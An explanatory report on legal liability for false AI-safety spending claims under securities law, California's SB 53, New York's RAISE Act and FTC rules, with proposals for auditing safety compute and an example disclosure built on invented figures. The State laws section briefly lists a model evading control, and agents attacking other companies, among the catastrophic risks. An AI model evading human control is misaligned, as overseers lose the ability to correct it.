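| Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Claims likely to mislead consumers | No | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order to stop |

All four apply only to statements that are material, which roughly means important to the people who rely on them.

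### Securities law

Section 11 is the strictest of these laws. A company could be liable for a false safety budget in its prospectus even if the error was an honest mistake. Directors, and the executives who signed the filing, could defend themselves by showing that they had investigated properly.

An investor would still have to show that the figure was material, which under the Supreme Court's test means that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Anthropic's warnings would help the investor. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company told investors that failing to manage AI safety risks could harm its brand, business and finances. That would make it hard for Anthropic to argue that investors have no interest in its safety effort, though it might argue that they wouldn't care about the difference between 5% and 6%.

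A company can avoid the risk by leaving the figure out. Section 11 covers an omission only if the rules required the missing fact or another statement is misleading without it. No SEC rule specifically requires companies to disclose a safety budget.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the responsible development of AI. That duty doesn't set a minimum for safety spending. Delaware law also requires such corporations to report to their stockholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit, but the reports don't have to include safety figures.

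The prospectus contains many other figures, but two accounts of it mention none for safety staff or spending, and the earlier draft gave none for safety research. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) counts 88 risk factors and reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, and that headcount grew by about 170% in a year.

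Anthropic committed $200 million to work with governments on how AI is changing economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The money may help people adapt to AI, but it doesn't make Anthropic's models safer.

Another figure in the prospectus undermines the argument that safety is too hard to measure. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. To do this, the company had to decide what counted as a violation and then find customers who were probably hiding it. It could also give investors a range for safety's share of compute, where it controls the records.

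The passages on safety are much less specific. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company's warning that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" in reducing catastrophic risks. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes another warning, that Anthropic's safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. Both warnings would be accurate whether safety received 2% of the company's compute or 20%. They also protect Anthropic, because an investor who loses money after a safety failure will have trouble claiming that the company didn't disclose the risk.

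In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the filing for containing little about risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. A prospectus written for the public would be a natural place to disclose safety spending and staffing.

The cover page of Anthropic's prospectus has the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy. However, National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that SEC staff may ask a company in writing to substantiate its business claims before a share sale. The agency normally publishes these letters and the replies, but not until at least 20 business days after its review ends. Anthropic filed its third public amendment on 17 November, so the letters could appear from about mid-December. They would show whether SEC staff asked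 for evidence of the company's safety effort.

Alphabet and Meta have been public for years and don't report AI safety spending as a separate item. Their annual reports for 2024 each gave a single total for research and development, about $49 billion at Alphabet and $44 billion at Meta. Starting with annual reports for 2027, a new US accounting rule will require public companies to break such totals down into items like employee compensation and depreciation. These items describe the type of expense rather than its purpose, so they still won't show how much a company spends on safety.

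Meta has published safety figures outside its accounts. In September 2021 the company, then called Facebook, announced that 40,000 people worked on safety and security and that it had spent more than $13 billion on this work since 2016. Much of the work dealt with harmful posts and fake accounts, so the figures can't be compared with a frontier developer's spending on alignment. But they show that a large company can choose to publish a safety headcount and a dollar total.

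### Vague statements and broken plans

Courts often dismiss investors' lawsuits over vague company statements because they consider the statements "puffery", praise too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. The health insurer Cigna had told investors it expected to keep allocating significant resources to compliance. Investors sued after regulators penalised the company, and in 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that its statements about compliance were too generic to support the case. By that standard, OpenAI's "large and growing teams" and Google DeepMind's "extensive team" would be too vague to support most lawsuits.

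Specific safety claims carry more legal risk than vague ones. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors sued Massey Energy, a coal company that had told them safety came first and had published an injury rate they alleged was too low. A judge allowed the case to proceed, and it settled for $265 million. The risk of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to make vague claims instead of publishing the numbers readers need.

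A 1995 federal law gives many forward-looking statements, including plans, extra protection if the company adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, though courts apply a similar principle to them. It does cover the annual and quarterly reports that Anthropic now has to file. A promise can still be fraudulent if the company never meant to keep it. Proving this about OpenAI's 2023 pledge would require evidence of what its leaders intended in July 2023. Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic would be relevant, but she made it later and the account is second-hand.

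An executive's essay isn't part of a prospectus, so Section 11 doesn't apply to Amodei's November claims about staff transfers. Rule 10b-5 could apply because Anthropic's shares were already trading. His claim that dozens of people had moved was about the past, and the company's records could show it to be false. But investors who sue under this rule must also show that the false statement caused them a loss, usually because the price fell when the truth came out. Even if investors learned that Anthropic had moved only ten people, the price might not fall. The SEC doesn't have to prove such a loss, so it could still bring a case.

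### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

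Whether a claim like "we spend X% on safety" is covered depends on what the company counts as safety. A false figure for the monitoring of agents that might attack other companies would very probably be covered, because such monitoring manages one of the listed risks. Anthropic's 6% includes alignment research and evaluations, so it is probably covered too. If a company's safety total were mostly privacy work and spam filters, the connection to catastrophic risk would be weak.

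A company that answers questions about dangerous models by publishing how much compute it devotes to safety wants readers to conclude that it is managing the danger. A developer could argue that a budget is only an input and doesn't describe how the company manages risk, but this argument seems weak for that reason. No court is known to have decided the point.

The good-faith exception protects a statement that was both honest and reasonable in the circumstances. If Anthropic sorted its July projects carefully and later found that the true share was 5%, the exception should cover it. It would not cover a company that relabelled product work as safety the day before counting. Cases between these two are harder to judge, such as when a company uses a generous definition of safety work but discloses it in a footnote.

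The penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is small for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The publicity and the investigation would probably hurt such a company more than the fine.

SB 53 can also make a company's plan legally binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework and can be penalised for failing to follow it. If OpenAI had written its 20% pledge into such a framework after the law took effect, the attorney general could have enforced the pledge. This gives companies a reason to leave spending promises out of their frameworks.

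OpenAI's two safety frameworks show that how enforceable a promise is can depend on which document contains it. In May 2026, the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new document narrower and weaker. For example, the older framework includes working with third parties on evaluations and safeguard testing, while the new one states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". A promise that appears only in the older framework is harder to enforce under SB 53, though a false statement about keeping it could still be a violation.

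New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will let the state's attorney general sue large developers for false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Audits are more promising than penalties for catching a false figure, because an auditor can look for the error before anyone complains. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework would have no reason to examine a safety budget that the framework doesn't mention.

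### Consumer protection

Under the FTC's standard, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025, the FTC alleged that independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the company had trained the underlying model only on academic writing. Workado agreed to an order requiring reliable evidence for future accuracy claims, and paid no fine. A safety percentage can mislead in the same way if a company measures it on a narrow set of work and advertises it as if it applied generally.

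The FTC would find it harder to show that a safety budget affects what consumers buy than to show that accuracy does, because a budget is a fact about the company rather than a feature of the product. The case would be strongest if a developer advertised the figure, for instance by telling parents that it used a fifth of its compute to keep a chatbot safe.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had been under way for weeks. Neither the confirmation nor the early reports established that the FTC was examining claims about safety resources. The agency can demand internal documents, so it could check a company's published figures against them.

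### How a false figure would come to light

These laws punish false statements but do little to reveal them. Investors who sue usually can't demand internal documents until a judge decides their complaint is strong enough to proceed. They first need evidence from another source, which for safety compute is probably an employee or a journalist with sources inside the company.

Employees are better protected than they were when OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former staff with the loss of their equity. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a violation to the authorities. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their information leads to large penalties. A researcher who knew that her company had made up the share of resources it claimed to devote to safety could report it to the SEC and might receive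 a large award. But she would need to know the company's total as well as her own team's allocation, and few people know both.

Court testimony can also reveal facts that a company hasn't published. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. Testimony under oath is more credible than a blog post, but the trial wasn't about safety budgets.

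### Checks the companies have agreed to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Its announced terms don't require companies to publish their safety staffing, compute or spending. An external auditor could check such figures if a company included them in the audit's scope, so the scope matters more than having an auditor.

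OpenAI has a firmer obligation, because it agreed to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission when California and Delaware allowed it to restructure in October 2025. Not For Private Gain wants the first report to include specific numbers, which readers can follow over time, on the funding, staff and access to technology that the company gives its Safety and Security Committee. The group found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The requested numbers would cover only resources for oversight, a small part of a safety budget, but it would be hard for OpenAI to inflate them without the committee noticing.

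Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as committing the company to this even if its competitors don't slow down. An evaluator who really had such access could look up how many people belong to a team, see which requests for compute managers refused, and ask researchers how they spend their time. But the pledges are about assessing safety practices and don't specifically promise a check of staff or spending. No embedded evaluator is publicly known to have reported on either.

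The closest precedent for an outside check on safety resources is METR's review of Anthropic, in which METR's researchers interviewed staff and examined internal data. As the Associated Press describes it, the review was about the speed of development, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's 6% figure. But it shows that an outside group can get the kind of access such a check would need.

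### What auditors and companies would record

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a system in which independent auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI in October 2024. The more certainty an audit is meant to provide, the more access auditors would get to compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews.

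The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At level 2 they see more internal material and look at the organisation as a whole. They could rule out significant deception only at level 4, and Brundage and colleagues don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. A level 1 audit of a safety budget might catch an arithmetical mistake but miss a dishonest list of projects, so a report that calls a figure "audited" should state the level.

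Auditors also need independence from the company that pays them. Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding stops being valid. This would be useful for safety budgets, since a share confirmed in June may be wrong by September if the company has doubled its compute.

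The metrics proposed by the research organisation GovAI would give auditors records to check. Chan and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for companies to record researcher headcount, how compute is distributed among research activities, and compute's share of research spending. A company mainly has to assemble existing data for headcount, but it needs a system that classifies jobs for compute. Recording how researchers divide their time takes more work, because the company would have to introduce tracking software and protect employees' privacy. It would also have to record safety research separately from other research before auditors could use these records to check safety claims.

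Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the compute figures confidentially and perhaps publish only totals for the industry. The public couldn't detect one company's false claim from an industry total. If five equally large developers reported shares that averaged 5%, one could be at 1% and another at 9%. But officials could compare each company's figures with its public statements, and a developer that knew this would have less reason to exaggerate.

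### A sentence that could be checked

A company could state all five parts of a checkable claim in one sentence. The figures here are invented:

> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, our company used 2 billion H100-hours of compute in total. Alignment research, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities used 100 million of those hours (5%), not counting monitoring or projects that also improved capabilities. An independent auditor with access to our job logs confirmed a share of at least 4%.

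This sentence would be false when published if the company had secretly counted product work as safety. It contains no adjective that a lawyer could dismiss as puffery and no plan that could change with circumstances. It would fairly clearly fall under SB 53, because alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities both concern catastrophic risk.

The auditor confirms a minimum because the main worry is that a company will overstate its safety work. This is much easier than looking for hidden capabilities research, because the auditor can concentrate on the 5% that the company labelled as safety instead of searching everything it does. She must also confirm the total, which she can do with chip inventories and cloud bills.

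Suppose she draws 60 samples from the safety jobs, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size, and finds that 6 were really product work. Her best estimate is that 10% of the claimed safety compute was mislabelled, though with a sample of that size the true rate is probably between about 2% and 18%. Safety's real share of all compute would then be between 4.1% and 4.9%, which supports the claim of at least 4%. This margin of error is far smaller than the roughly 6% that Dean and Larsen expect when an audit must cover all of a company's work.

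### Secrecy, cost and definitions

A company worried that compute figures would reveal its plans to rivals could publish only the percentage and show the auditor the underlying hours. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read sensitive records on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. A public company also has a weaker case for secrecy. Anthropic, for example, already has to publish its compute and infrastructure spending every quarter.

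Cost is a more serious objection for small developers than for large ones. In the example above, if each of the 60 jobs took half a day to review, the auditor would need about 30 working days per quarter, plus help from the company's staff. A developer with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue can afford that. Classifying the jobs takes more work than reviewing them, but Anthropic has already done it for a week of research compute, and could save effort by labelling jobs when researchers submit them.

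Reasonable people disagree about whether repairing a faulty training environment is safety work, so the dispute over definitions will continue. Financial reporting has the same problem. Anthropic's "adjusted" operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 was 11%, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by thezvi. That margin implies a profit of about $1.8 billion, but under standard accounting rules the company had an operating loss of $567 million. The SEC allows adjusted figures but requires companies to show how they got from the standard figure to the adjusted one.

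Safety figures have no standard definition, so a company would have to publish its own and keep using it. It could report a narrow figure that excludes all mixed work and a broad one that includes it. If it changed the definition, it would recalculate the previous year's figures, as companies often do after changing how they divide their business. Readers could then see whether the company was doing more safety work, even if they disagreed about which work should count.
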